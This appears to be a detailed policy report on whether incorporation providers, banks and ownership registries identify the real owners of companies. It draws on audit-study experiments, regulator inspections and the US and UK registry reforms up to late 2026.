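Britain is his main example of rules without inspection. An EU directive of 2005 required British providers to identify their customers, but in the audit studies they still did worse than providers in most offshore centres. Several large providers argued that selling a company was a one-off transaction and therefore exempt, even though many went on to sell the same client nominee directors and other services. The tax authority was responsible for enforcement, a task far from its main job of raising revenue. According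 to enquiries by the campaign group Global Witness, it may never have inspected a single provider for compliance with this rule.

At the other extreme, Jersey and the Cayman Islands kept their perfect records even when the customer offered to pay extra. Jersey Finance, the island's industry body, publicised Jersey's record and commissioned Sharman's 2016 paper, in which he argues that licensed providers may work better than central registries. The researchers had collected the data before Jersey Finance commissioned the paper, so it did not influence them. But Jersey's record rests on a small number of approaches, and it cannot show how much licensing achieved by itself, because Jersey also has an unusual registry whose staff check owners' identities before they approve a company.

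Countries did not adopt licensing at random, and offshore providers differ from others in ways that could also make them stricter. They specialise in foreign clients, they were more likely to know the international standards, and their governments depend on the industry's reputation. Denmark also had a perfect record, although it belonged to the group of rich countries that put pressure on offshore centres. So licensing with inspection may not be the only way to get providers to ask for identification. The British case supports Sharman's view that a legal duty alone does little, but it is evidence from only one country.

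Offshore providers also reacted more to the wording of the emails. When the customer mentioned penalties, requests for certified identification fell from 40% of approaches to 24%, and fewer firms replied. Refusals rose from 6% to 14% when he appealed to norms. Both results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Allred and colleagues suggest that firms that would normally have asked for documents ignored the customer who mentioned penalties, and that others refused the one who appealed to norms because he seemed insincere. In OECD countries, none of these versions had a significant effect.

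### What Cayman inspectors found

Emailing a provider can show what it asks a new customer for, but only an inspector can see what it keeps on file. The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority's *2021 Review of Trust and Corporate Services Providers Compliance* (2022) reports inspection results for two successive years. For 2021, inspectors examined 359 randomly selected customer files at 16 providers.

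| Weakness | Files affected, 2020 | Files affected, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and verifying beneficial owners and authorised persons | 15% | 4% |
| Missing or inadequate due diligence documents | 38% | 32% |
| Source of the customer's money | 58% | 10% |
| Purpose of the business | 49% | 3% |
| Monitoring after the customer was accepted | 58% | 25% |

These figures are consistent with the perfect score in the email study, because a provider can insist on a passport before forming a company and then fail to replace it when it expires. The 4% includes files with expired or uncertified documents as well as files with none, so the share of owners who were entirely unidentified was probably smaller. The inspectors found more problems with keeping documents in order and monitoring customers afterwards. Both matter when a company changes hands, because a provider that does not update its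 file may still hold the passport of a former owner.

The improvement from 2020 to 2021 is less certain. The regulator inspected a selected group of providers in 2020 but drew the 2021 figures from that year's routine inspections, so the second group may have been better run to begin with. The regulator also has an interest in reporting progress, but it published failures that a government concerned only with appearances would have kept quiet. The inspections also show that Cayman providers face a kind of scrutiny that British ones apparently did not.

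### Rules on paper and behaviour

If inspection matters as much as Sharman thinks, countries with stricter written rules should perform only somewhat better than others. A team led by Daniel Haberly, Alex Cobham and Valentina Gullo built the Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF) dataset, which makes it possible to check this. It records the written rules of 61 jurisdictions on matters such as banking secrecy, bearer shares, money laundering offences and customer checks for each year from 1990 to 2015. Some items, including the registration of beneficial owners, start only in 2000.

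The team combined these items into one score for each jurisdiction using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the pattern the items have most in common. This meant they didn't have to decide by hand how much a ban on bearer shares should count compared with, say, a duty to report suspicious transactions. In 1990 every jurisdiction would have scored poorly by later standards. By 2000 most rich countries had improved while many offshore centres lagged behind, but by 2015 the offshore centres generally had the stricter rules.

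Findley and colleagues compared each place's rules score for 2010 with how well its providers had complied in the first round of emails, leaving out places with fewer than ten responses. The two measures rose together (correlation of about 0.41). The r-squared was 0.17, meaning that a straight line relating compliance to the rules score accounts for 17% of the variation in compliance between places.

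The researchers called this a relatively strong relationship, which seems generous. Their chart names 22 jurisdictions, and if those are the whole sample, the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But there is good reason to expect a loose fit even if rules matter, because the score includes many laws unrelated to whether a provider asks for a passport, and a compliance rate based on ten replies can easily be far off. The fit is also closer than the one for FATF's own grades.

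The United States was by far the most important exception among the major centres. Its providers complied much less than its written rules would suggest. British providers also did somewhat worse than expected, especially compared with those in Britain's overseas territories. These exceptions fit the idea that enforcement matters, but the comparison does not measure enforcement. It also cannot show that changing a rule changes behaviour, because it covers different places at one time, not the same places before and after a reform.

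### Did a decade of new rules help?

The second round of emails, in 2020–21, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. FATF had revised its standards in 2012, and many jurisdictions reformed their beneficial ownership laws in 2012–13, according to the RIFF data. Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 5,400 approaches, using a new, more thorough search that found over 6,000 providers.

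| Result, as a share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted other identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted none | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The figures for the second round add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from about 11 to 10, so an untraceable company had become slightly easier to find. The researchers thought the differences might be too small to support a strong conclusion, and concluded only that it was hard to argue that the rules had become more effective. The change looks larger among providers that replied and did not refuse. The share of these that wanted no identification rose from about 30% in the first round to about 40% in the second, while the share that wanted certified documents fell from about 34% to 23%.

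Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because each round included thousands of approaches, but a different mix of providers could. The researchers warned that their new search might have included more firms that serve only local clients, and that the industry had changed. Some providers had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, and others had entered the market.

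American firms were much laxer than the rest, so a larger share of them in the second round would be enough to raise the overall rate. In the first round they made up about one in six of the providers that replied without refusing. If that share had risen to one in three, the overall rate would have gone from 30% to 40% without any firm changing its behaviour. Comparing the same firms in both rounds, or at least the same countries, would help to show whether firms had changed.

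The rise in refusals is a small point in favour of the new rules, since a refused customer gets no company. But the researchers found in both rounds that providers reacted little to how risky the customer seemed. This fits a complaint from FATF's own leaders that firms treat the checks as boxes to tick. The rules written between the two rounds also focused on ownership registries, many of which did not require proof of identity. A new disclosure law could therefore apply to a provider without giving it any more reason to ask a customer for a passport.

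## Are banks stricter than incorporation providers?

An untraceable company is of limited use without a bank account, so if banks always identified the owner, it would matter less that some incorporation providers do not ask who the owner is. Sharman's small 2010 study was somewhat encouraging, because most of the providers that had offered him a company without identification wanted documents when he also asked for an account.

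Findley, Nielson and Sharman gathered better evidence about ten years after their first shell-company emails. For *Banking bad*, published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2025, they asked thousands of banks for accounts on behalf of companies they had set up for the experiment. Banks did better than incorporation providers. About one in ten of the banks that replied broke the identification rules, compared with about one in four replies from providers in the second round of shell-company emails. However, many banks did not say whose passport they wanted, and banks did not ask for the owner's identification more often when the company came from a risky country.

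### A dozen real companies

The researchers set up a dozen real companies, and research assistants wrote to banks under their own names as the companies' representatives. The researchers could not use invented customers because a written lie to a bank can be a crime. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a draft for a conference at the Central Bank of the Bahamas, describes the design and the main results. The published figures may differ from those in the draft.

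Each company's country of registration signalled its level of risk to the bank. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline. Other companies came from the United Kingdom, Delaware, California and two offshore centres, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption because they ranked 137th and 146th of 180 countries on a 2019 index of perceived corruption. Pakistan signalled terrorist financing. The researchers formed a trust there and applied to register a company, but the application was still pending after two years, and they disclosed this in their emails.

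In each email, the assistant said that the company was a consultancy working in two fields, such as education and feasibility studies, and needed a local-currency account that could send and receive international transfers. The assistant asked what the account would cost, how long it would take to open, and which documents the bank would need. The assistant also said that the company had recently done more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million of business, with the amount chosen at random. These sums came from research projects that the owner, one of the three professors, had carried out, so they were true in a stretched sense, but a bank would naturally take them for the company's own turnover.

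Half of the emails contained nothing more. The others added one or more of five statements, so there were 32 possible combinations, including none. Four mentioned, respectively, the rule on identifying owners, the company's wish to follow global standards, the penalties for breaking them, and enforcement by the country's central bank. The fifth said the owner would not disclose his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance to him. The researchers had also hoped to offer banks a bonus for skipping identification, but *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) explains that such an offer is illegal in some countries.

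The researchers took their list of banks from SWIFT, which runs the messaging system for international transfers. They found email addresses for about 5,000 head offices and branches, and wrote to each three times, three months apart. The draft also covers approaches to about 7,000 incorporation providers, which often arrange bank accounts for the companies they sell. This part of the study seems to have grown later, since a year after the draft Findley and colleagues counted 18,710 emails to providers, of which about 13,300 asked for bank accounts.

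Coders classified each exchange as no reply, a refusal, compliant or non-compliant. A compliant bank asked for the beneficial owner's identity document or wanted the owner to visit in person. A non-compliant bank was willing to open the account but did not ask for the owner's identification, even after repeated follow-up questions.

The researchers did not tell the banks about the study. They argued that their emails involved no active deception because they wanted accounts and planned to open several, so some banks would earn fees. That defence covers only a few banks, since the researchers sent more than 15,000 emails and needed only a handful of accounts. They argued more convincingly that researchers should hold rich and powerful actors to account, and a bank can bear the burden of answering an email more easily than most research subjects can.

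### How often banks failed to identify the owner

Excluding automatic replies, banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails (22.7%). According to a December 2022 Guardian report, reposted by the compliance consultancy Comsure as *Banks failing to comply with FINACIAL CRIME LAWS inc Sanctions lists* (2022), one in 30 banks did not comply, or one in ten of those that replied.

Those two rates imply that a third of the banks replied, which is more than 22.7%. The difference is probably that the Guardian's figures count banks and the draft's count emails. Each bank received three emails and would count as having replied even if it answered only one. If so, one in 30 banks gave at least one non-compliant reply, and the share of emails that got such a reply is between one in 90, if each of those banks gave one, and one in 30, if each gave three. A customer writing to banks at random would then need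 between 30 and 90 emails to get one non-compliant offer, compared with about ten to get an untraceable company from a provider.

| | Non-compliant, as a share of those approached | Non-compliant, as a share of those that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Banks asked for an account, 2020–21 | 3% | 10% |
| Providers asked for a company, 2010–11 | 9% | 22% |
| Providers asked for a company, 2020–21 | 10% | about 26% |

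(The figures for providers count emails, while those for banks probably count banks.)

The emails also differed in ways that make the comparison rough. In the shell-company emails the customer was the owner, so a provider that asked for "your passport" had asked for the right one. The assistants who wrote to banks only represented the owner, so a bank could also fail by asking for the assistant's passport instead of the owner's. That suggests the real gap is wider than the table shows. However, the invented consultants openly asked for confidentiality and lower taxes, which most of the emails to banks did not, and nobody knows how banks would have answered the consultants.

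Still, the gap is large, as one would expect. Banks everywhere are regulated and have compliance departments, and a serious failure can cost a bank billions of dollars, while many incorporation providers have no regulator.

### Why most banks did not reply

Before the experiment, the researchers sent every bank on their list a harmless enquiry, asking whether the bank served international customers and whether a company account could later be upgraded to take card payments. About 75% of the banks did not answer. In the experiment, 77% of emails went unanswered, so the request for an account seems to explain very little of the silence.

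The team then telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied, to find out why. More than three-quarters were unreachable on their published numbers. At some of the others, the staff did not share a language with the caller. One bank had dismissed the employee who received the emails. A few, in Papua New Guinea, Switzerland and Austria, said they could not open accounts for customers abroad or had to see the customer in person.

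Most of these banks, like most of the silent providers, probably never deal with strangers by email. The one-in-ten rate is therefore the more useful one for a foreign customer who wants to do everything by email. But banks that ignore email still open accounts in branches, through apps and for customers introduced by a lawyer or provider. The experiment does not show how strict they are in these cases, which probably include most of the companies that banks take on.

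### Whose passport?

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's. Some of these banks and providers said the representative's passport would be enough, and others did not say whose documents they needed. The draft does not report this result separately for banks and providers.

This is a large share, and it is hard to reconcile with a non-compliance rate of one in ten unless many of the vague replies were clarified later. The coding rules suggest they were. When a bank asked for a passport without saying whose, the assistant wrote back to find out, and the bank counted as non-compliant only if it still did not ask for the owner's. Many banks therefore seem to have specified the owner only after this follow-up. A customer with something to hide would skip the follow-up, send the representative's passport and wait to see whether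 the bank objected, so he might get past more than one bank in ten. Some banks would no doubt notice that the owner's passport was missing when they processed the application, but the emails cannot show how many.

Findley and colleagues point out that a passport is easy to require as standard, because a clerk can see whether the file contains one. Establishing that the person in the photograph owns the company takes judgement, because people can own or control a company in many ways, and nominees make ownership even harder to establish.

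### Did riskier companies get closer checks?

The table shows how banks' treatment of each company differed from their treatment of the Australian and New Zealand ones. It includes only differences that were statistically significant.

| Company's home | Intended signal | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Large financial centre | Fewer replies |
| United States | Dominant financial power | Fewer replies |
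| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | Tax haven | Fewer replies, fewer compliant replies |
| Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh | Corruption | Fewer replies |
| Pakistan | Terrorist financing | Fewer replies, more refusals, fewer compliant and fewer non-compliant replies |

Of the five added statements, only the owner's insistence on secrecy made a clear difference. It led to more refusals and fewer replies of the other two kinds. Banks therefore turned away more of the two most alarming kinds of customer. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks simply accept or reject customers and do not adjust how thoroughly they check the ones they accept.

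Under FATF's standard, banks should refuse a customer whose owner will not identify himself. The banks that turned this customer away were therefore following the rules, so the secrecy result is more encouraging than it appears in the draft.

The draft's broader claim that the risk-based approach has failed also goes beyond what the four outcomes can show. Banks must identify the owner of every company, safe or risky. If a bank always did this, it would be complying fully, but its compliance rate would not vary with risk. Closer scrutiny of a risky customer means steps such as demanding a certified copy or evidence of where the money came from. The researchers merged requests for certified and uncertified copies into one category, and they did not code questions about the source of the money. A bank might also ask those questions only after receiving an application. The experiment is better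 evidence about the banks that did not ask for the owner's identification. They could have been stricter with risky companies, but their number did not fall significantly when the company was from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh.

The researchers described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk" in their 2021 draft, but later as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects, in the summary that accompanies their published data (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*). The milder description fits the results better, because every company outside the baseline countries received fewer replies.

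Banks did not treat a company claiming $30 million in business significantly differently from one claiming $500,000. This counts against the idea that banks knowingly relax the rules for profitable customers, at least at this stage. It is weaker evidence about how they treat clients whose fees they can already see, because a turnover figure in an unsolicited email is easy to make up and the employee who answers the general inbox may gain nothing from a large new account.

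### Three explanations

The researchers compared three explanations for these results. The first, that banks weigh risk against reward, had little support. Banks were only slightly warier of a Pakistani trust than of a New Zealand company, and no keener on $30 million than on $500,000.

The second explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's judgement departs from careful calculation. A clerk who associates Pakistan with terrorism might overreact to the name and overlook subtler warnings. Findley and colleagues found that this explanation fits some of their results but sometimes predicts larger effects than they observed.

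They favour a third explanation, organisational scripts, which are fixed routines that an organisation applies to every case of a kind. Banks write manuals and checklists so that employees do not decide for themselves which documents a customer needs. Many of the replies were plainly templates. If the employee who receives an enquiry about a company account sends everyone the same list of documents, the company's country and turnover will not affect the reply.

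Scripts explain well why banks did not react to money. They are harder to test on risk, because a script can include a list of risky countries. In their 2020 design paper, Findley and colleagues predicted that banks following scripts would react to the country of registration and to the demand for secrecy, and would ignore the other four statements. These predictions held for secrecy and for Pakistan. But the researchers also expected more compliance for companies from tax havens and found less, and they expected more refusals for companies from corrupt countries and found no significant increase. By 2021 they were citing banks' weak reaction to country risk as evidence for scripts. That reaction gives the explanation little support, because scripts could also have explained a strong one.

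Incorporation providers offered a sharper test of whether firms follow scripts or weigh risk against reward. Many providers are tiny, some with only one employee, so they should depend less on scripts than banks do and react more to risk. But if firms weigh risk against reward, providers should react less than banks, since regulators rarely punish them and they have less to fear from a bad customer. The January 2021 draft reported that providers were even less sensitive to risk than banks, which fits the risk-and-reward explanation and contradicts the script explanation. Two months later, the abstract of a talk by Nielson (2021) described providers as less influenced by scripts and more sensitive to risk. The two accounts cannot both be right, so this comparison should not count for either explanation. The published summary makes the suitably cautious claim that banks' behaviour "may be consistent"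 with scripts.

### What scholars expected

Before they analysed the results, the researchers described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy and asked them to predict the replies to each version of the email. The scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk, and predicted many more differences between versions, and much larger ones, than the experiment found.

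The survey guards against hindsight bias, since people who read that banks follow routines may feel they already knew it. But the predictions and results can't be compared exactly, because the scholars estimated rates for five outcomes, including partial compliance, and the researchers later reduced these to four. The scholars were also experts on international politics who may have known more about the rules than about how banks handle email inquiries, so compliance officers might have made more accurate predictions.

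### A risk that providers did notice

*Financial Sanctions on Russia* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2022) describes a harsher test that the same team ran on incorporation providers. The team wrote in the names of Russian officials under sanctions, asking for shell companies and bank accounts, and compared the replies with those to people not under sanctions. It was impersonating real people, which it had not done in its emails to banks. A firm could have spotted the officials by checking the customer's name against a public list.

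The Guardian reported that in 2020–21 one in 20 firms did not comply, or one in six of those that replied. The sanctioned officials did almost as well as low-risk customers. One firm explained how a Russian client could avoid the sanctions by using an existing company with a nominee director and shareholder in place. Sharman said breaking these sanctions would take a day, since sending 20 emails is little work.

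The researchers repeated the test in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This time, sanctioned names were far less likely to get a reply. Firms behaved much the same whether or not their country had the relevant sanctions laws, so the researchers attributed the change to the war rather than to those laws.

Providers became much warier within about a year because the war was so widely known, without any new routine that the researchers could identify. This complicates the picture of firms that cannot react to risk. But the change took constant news coverage, which few of the risks that banks and providers must watch for receive.

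### What regulators have found inside banks

Bank regulators, like the Cayman inspectors, have found failures in customer files that no email would reveal. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, examined how banks handled customers who posed a high risk of money laundering. Findley and colleagues report that a third of the banks had not established the real owner of company accounts even where that risk was very high. More than half had skipped the extra checks that risky customers require, and some explained that the customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

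The staff who gave those excuses had used their own judgement instead of following a script, and it had led them to trust people they liked. Under a rigid routine, they would at least have put a passport in the file, so giving employees more discretion would not necessarily improve the checks.

More recent findings are more consistent with firms following scripts. Comsure's *FCA findings report on CDD, EDD and ongoing due diligence controls* summarises a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's current financial regulator. The review found that firms could not consistently justify their customers' risk ratings and gave no clear reasons for the level of checking they had chosen. Sometimes the employees who accepted customers also checked the quality of that work. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had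 "a 100% failure rate". He surely meant to provoke, since the experiment found that most banks that replied did not break the rule it tested.

In July 2025 the FCA fined Monzo, a British app-based bank, £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime between 2018 and 2020, including its checks on new customers. Some customers had opened accounts with addresses such as Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street. In August 2020 the FCA barred the bank from accepting new high-risk customers, but by June 2022 it had signed up more than 34,000 of them. An email asking Monzo which documents it required would not have revealed these failures.

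The American case against TD Bank shows a different weakness. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that it left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Five employees also helped criminal groups open and maintain accounts used to launder $39 million to Colombia, and identification rules can do little to stop that kind of collusion.

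The two punished banks show that a bank can ask for the right documents and still fail later, when it processes the application or monitors the account. We can't infer from these cases how common such failures are, because regulators publicise the worst ones.

Banks have also been important customers of the incorporation industry. According to figures cited in the 2020 design paper, banks bought about 15,600 shell companies from the Panamanian provider Mossack Fonseca, and HSBC alone ordered 2,300. In those cases the bank had obtained the company itself, so it was not an independent second check.

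### Refusing lawful customers

A bank can lower its non-compliance rate by refusing more people, without identifying anyone. In the experiment, all of the companies and trusts belonged to a professor who was willing to prove who he was, so every bank that turned away the Pakistani trust because of its country refused a lawful customer. The same refusal would have kept out a terrorist financier, but the bank could not tell the two apart because it had not checked.

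Refusing or closing accounts for whole groups of customers in this way is called de-risking, or debanking. The review *International perspectives on de-risking* examined over 70 documents from central banks, regulators and others in several countries. It reports that people without an account struggle to receive a salary or make basic payments, and that charities struggle to raise money and distribute aid.

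Account closures became a prominent issue in Britain in 2023, when the politician Nigel Farage said that the private bank Coutts had closed his account because of his opinions. *Debanked* (Whyte, 2024), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, reports that the FCA found politically motivated closures to be extremely rare. The FCA may have missed some cases, because a bank is unlikely to record such a motive. But Whyte accepts the finding, even though the institute is unlikely to defend regulation, and argues that the real problem lies elsewhere. British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22. Banks also close accounts used for fraud, so that figure alone does not show how many of the customers were lawful.

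Bank checks seem to burden some customers more than others. Comsure's *Financial crime* relays a January 2026 Guardian article about British Muslims who had lost bank services or struggled to use them, including Somali-British families whose banks repeatedly questioned them about simple cultural retreats. These accounts can't establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which a connection with Pakistan raised the number of refusals.

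In the United States, politicians have focused on refusals linked to politics, religion and unpopular industries. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which told regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk" and to look for banks that had shut out customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. In October two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to carry out the instruction on reputation risk. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries such as oil and gas, firearms and digital assets between 2020 and 2023.

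FinCEN's proposal to let banks ask about owners' immigration status pushes banks partly in the opposite direction. A bank could satisfy both policies by assessing each customer separately, as the executive order calls for. But that costs far more than using a standard list of documents or a standard refusal, so a bank may still find it cheaper to turn away a small company that will pay little in fees.

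## Do ownership registries record the real owner?

American banks mostly have to rely on what a company tells them about who owns it. With an ownership registry, a bank could compare the name on an application with the government's record, and an investigator could find the owner of a company that had never had a bank account. But the company usually supplies the registry's information too. If it gives the same wrong name to both, the records will match, and the bank may become more confident in that name.

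Britain now verifies the identity of the people companies name, but doesn't check whether those people control the companies. EU countries have registries, but many have restricted who can see them. The United States no longer asks American companies who owns them and plans to delete the answers it has received.

### What a registry does with a name

A company, or someone acting for it, files the names of its beneficial owners, usually with their dates of birth, addresses and the nature of their control. It must update the entry when the owners change. The main systems differ more in what happens after filing than in what companies must file.

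| | United States, before March 2025 | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The company | The company | The company |
| Who verifies the named person | Nobody | Companies House or an authorised provider | Varies by country |
| Who may look | Officials, and banks with the customer's consent | Anyone | Officials, gatekeepers and people with a legitimate interest; in some countries, anyone |
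| Maximum prison term for a knowingly false entry | Two years | Two years | Varies by country |

A registry that verifies nothing would record the retired schoolteacher as her company's owner, and would also record a woman who does not exist. If the registry verifies identity, the company must find a real person who will go through the check, or impersonate one well enough to pass it. That is harder, but the entry would still be false. To discover this, someone would have to find out who instructs the staff, approves the contracts and receives the money. A registrar with millions of companies cannot do that for each of them, but could do it for a few that look suspicious.

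A registry that doesn't verify its entries relies on penalties to deter false ones, and penalties deter people only if somebody is likely to notice the false entry. Public access helps, because a journalist, a creditor or a former business partner may recognise that a name is wrong. British and EU gatekeepers must also report discrepancies between the registry and what they know about a customer, but this adds little if they know only what the customer told them.

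### America's short-lived registry

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create a federal registry, and FinCEN's reporting rule took effect three years later. The rule covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). A company had to name its 25% owners and everyone with substantial control over it, whereas a bank requires only one person with such control. Companies formed from 2024 also had to name whoever filed their formation papers, so an investigator could have questioned those people even if the owner's name was false.

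Most companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) reports that an appeals court restored the requirement on 23 December, and that other judges on the same court removed it again on 26 December. The last nationwide order lapsed in February 2025, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March. Before that date, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American companies or citizens.

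An interim rule of 26 March 2025 then exempted every company formed in the United States. It also excused foreign companies from naming owners who are US persons (broadly, citizens and residents). The final rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), made both exemptions permanent from 14 August 2026.

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, and both did. The Treasury's main reason for the exemption was cost. The interim rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), cited an earlier estimate of $21.7 billion in labour costs for initial reports in the first year, or about $680 per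 company. In later years initial reports would cost $3.3 billion and updates $2.3 billion. The Treasury also argued that most small businesses are legitimate and that investigators have other tools, which Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* lists as including subpoenas and banks' own records.

These costs are substantial, and they fall mostly on honest small businesses such as bakeries and plumbing firms. But companies that had already filed could not recover what they had spent, so the exemption saved them only the cost of updates. The Treasury also had no comparable figure for the value of the information it was giving up, and FinCEN acknowledged that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate it.

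The alternatives also have gaps. Banks know only about companies that apply for an account, and a subpoena is little use to an investigator who does not know which bank to send it to. In its 2022 risk assessments, the Treasury had identified the lack of timely access to ownership information as a key weakness in the American system. In the interim rule, it acknowledged that exempting domestic companies could create risks and pointed to the bank checks as a partial remedy.

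A FATF report that FinCEN cites is weak support for treating foreign companies as riskier than domestic ones. Most of the report's shell-company cases included a company from a foreign jurisdiction, but the cases came from many countries, and a Delaware company is foreign to a French investigator. The audit studies don't support trusting domestic companies more, since American providers were much laxer than those elsewhere.

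Critics of the final rule focused on how criminals could exploit it. In Leddy (2026), *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. argues that it hinders investigations of drug cartels' finances while the government claims to be putting maximum pressure on the cartels. The FACT Coalition, another campaign group, warns that the United States may now do badly in its current FATF assessment, a reasonable fear given FATF's standard on ownership registries. Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) reports that organisations representing law enforcement and four senators also criticised the change.

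### Who still has to report

Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state must still report. They need to name only owners who are not US persons, so a company owned entirely by US persons names nobody. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered, less than one in a thousand of the original 32 million. Even these can easily avoid reporting by forming an American subsidiary and trading through it.

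The Treasury also plans to delete what exempt companies and people have reported. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will delete the records of anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, such as someone whose entry is linked to an American passport or driving licence. Foreigners can hold American driving licences, so this may also remove some owners who are not exempt. FinCEN expects to go through the database only once, and will keep information about US persons that arrives after 10 February 2027.

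New York is the only state with its own reporting law. Since January 2026 it has required some limited liability companies to report their owners to the state.

### Could a court or a later government restore it?

The Act is still law, so a later administration could write a new reporting rule without asking Congress. But it could not easily restore the deleted entries, and millions of companies would have to file again.

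A court might act sooner. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) sets out their three claims:

- Congress did not authorise the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies that the Act covered.
- FinCEN gave only conclusory reasons and did not adequately explain why it had departed from its earlier findings.
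- FinCEN announced the deletion without public comment, and it would break federal rules on keeping records.

The first claim depends on how far the power to exempt "any entity or class of entities" extends. The Treasury can point to that broad wording and to the Act's instruction to minimise burdens on companies. The states can answer that an exemption should not be so broad that it defeats the rule. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, note that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. That helps the states, but the same decision recognises that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, and here it gave the Treasury some. The second claim may be easier to win, because a court could find the Treasury's reasons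 inadequate without deciding how far the power extends, though the Treasury could then try again with better reasons.

According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting the data, and the exemptions apply while the case continues. Pinner's *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say* (2026) reports that county attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota have also told a federal court in Washington that the rollback is illegal.

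### Britain's register

Since 2016, British companies have had to name their people with significant control (PSCs). A PSC is broadly anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence in some other way. Anyone can search the register for free. For years Companies House, the registrar, accepted almost anything companies filed.

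In 2013 Kevin Brewer, who sold companies for a living, registered one that listed Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as its director and shareholder without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to expose how weak the system was. In 2018 he became the first person in Britain convicted of filing false company information, and had to pay more than £12,000. *The Companies We Keep*, a report published that year by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two on Britain's company register, including one not yet born.

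The infants on the register show how little Companies House was checking, since a computer could have caught them. We can't use them to estimate how many owners were hiding, because a false but plausible adult name would not stand out. In an August 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, Companies House (2025) wrote that it was still working to understand the extent of fraud in the register and relied on widely varying outside estimates.

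Compulsory identity verification began on 18 November 2025. New directors must verify their identity before they take up the post. Existing directors had to do so by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, an annual update to the register, and PSCs had their own 14-day windows. People can use a government app, answer security questions online or go to a Post Office (Companies House, 2025). They can also use an authorised provider, such as an accountant. Companies House can suspend or remove a provider that does not check properly, so these firms have more to lose than British incorporation providers seem to have had at the time of the first audit study.

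ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks after one year* (2026) reports the position on 11 November 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement | 88.1% |
| Companies on a compliance or enforcement pathway | 11.4% |
| Verified appointments | 12.18 million |
| Verified, as a share of appointments that were due | 85.55% |
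| Verified, as a share of all appointments | 82.94% |

These percentages imply that about 2.5 million appointments remained unverified, roughly 2.1 million of them overdue. Someone who is a director of three companies counts as three appointments. The number of verified appointments rose quickly towards the deadline. At the end of June, only 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had told Companies House of their verified identity, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). Many companies' annual statements were not yet due, so those low figures were not necessarily a sign of resistance.

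Companies House is also using its wider powers to question and correct filings. Its checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and found 14,000 wrong addresses for PSCs. Better detection also stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations, according to Companies House figures reported in ABC Money. These improvements are useful, but a corrected address does not show that the person who lives there runs the company.

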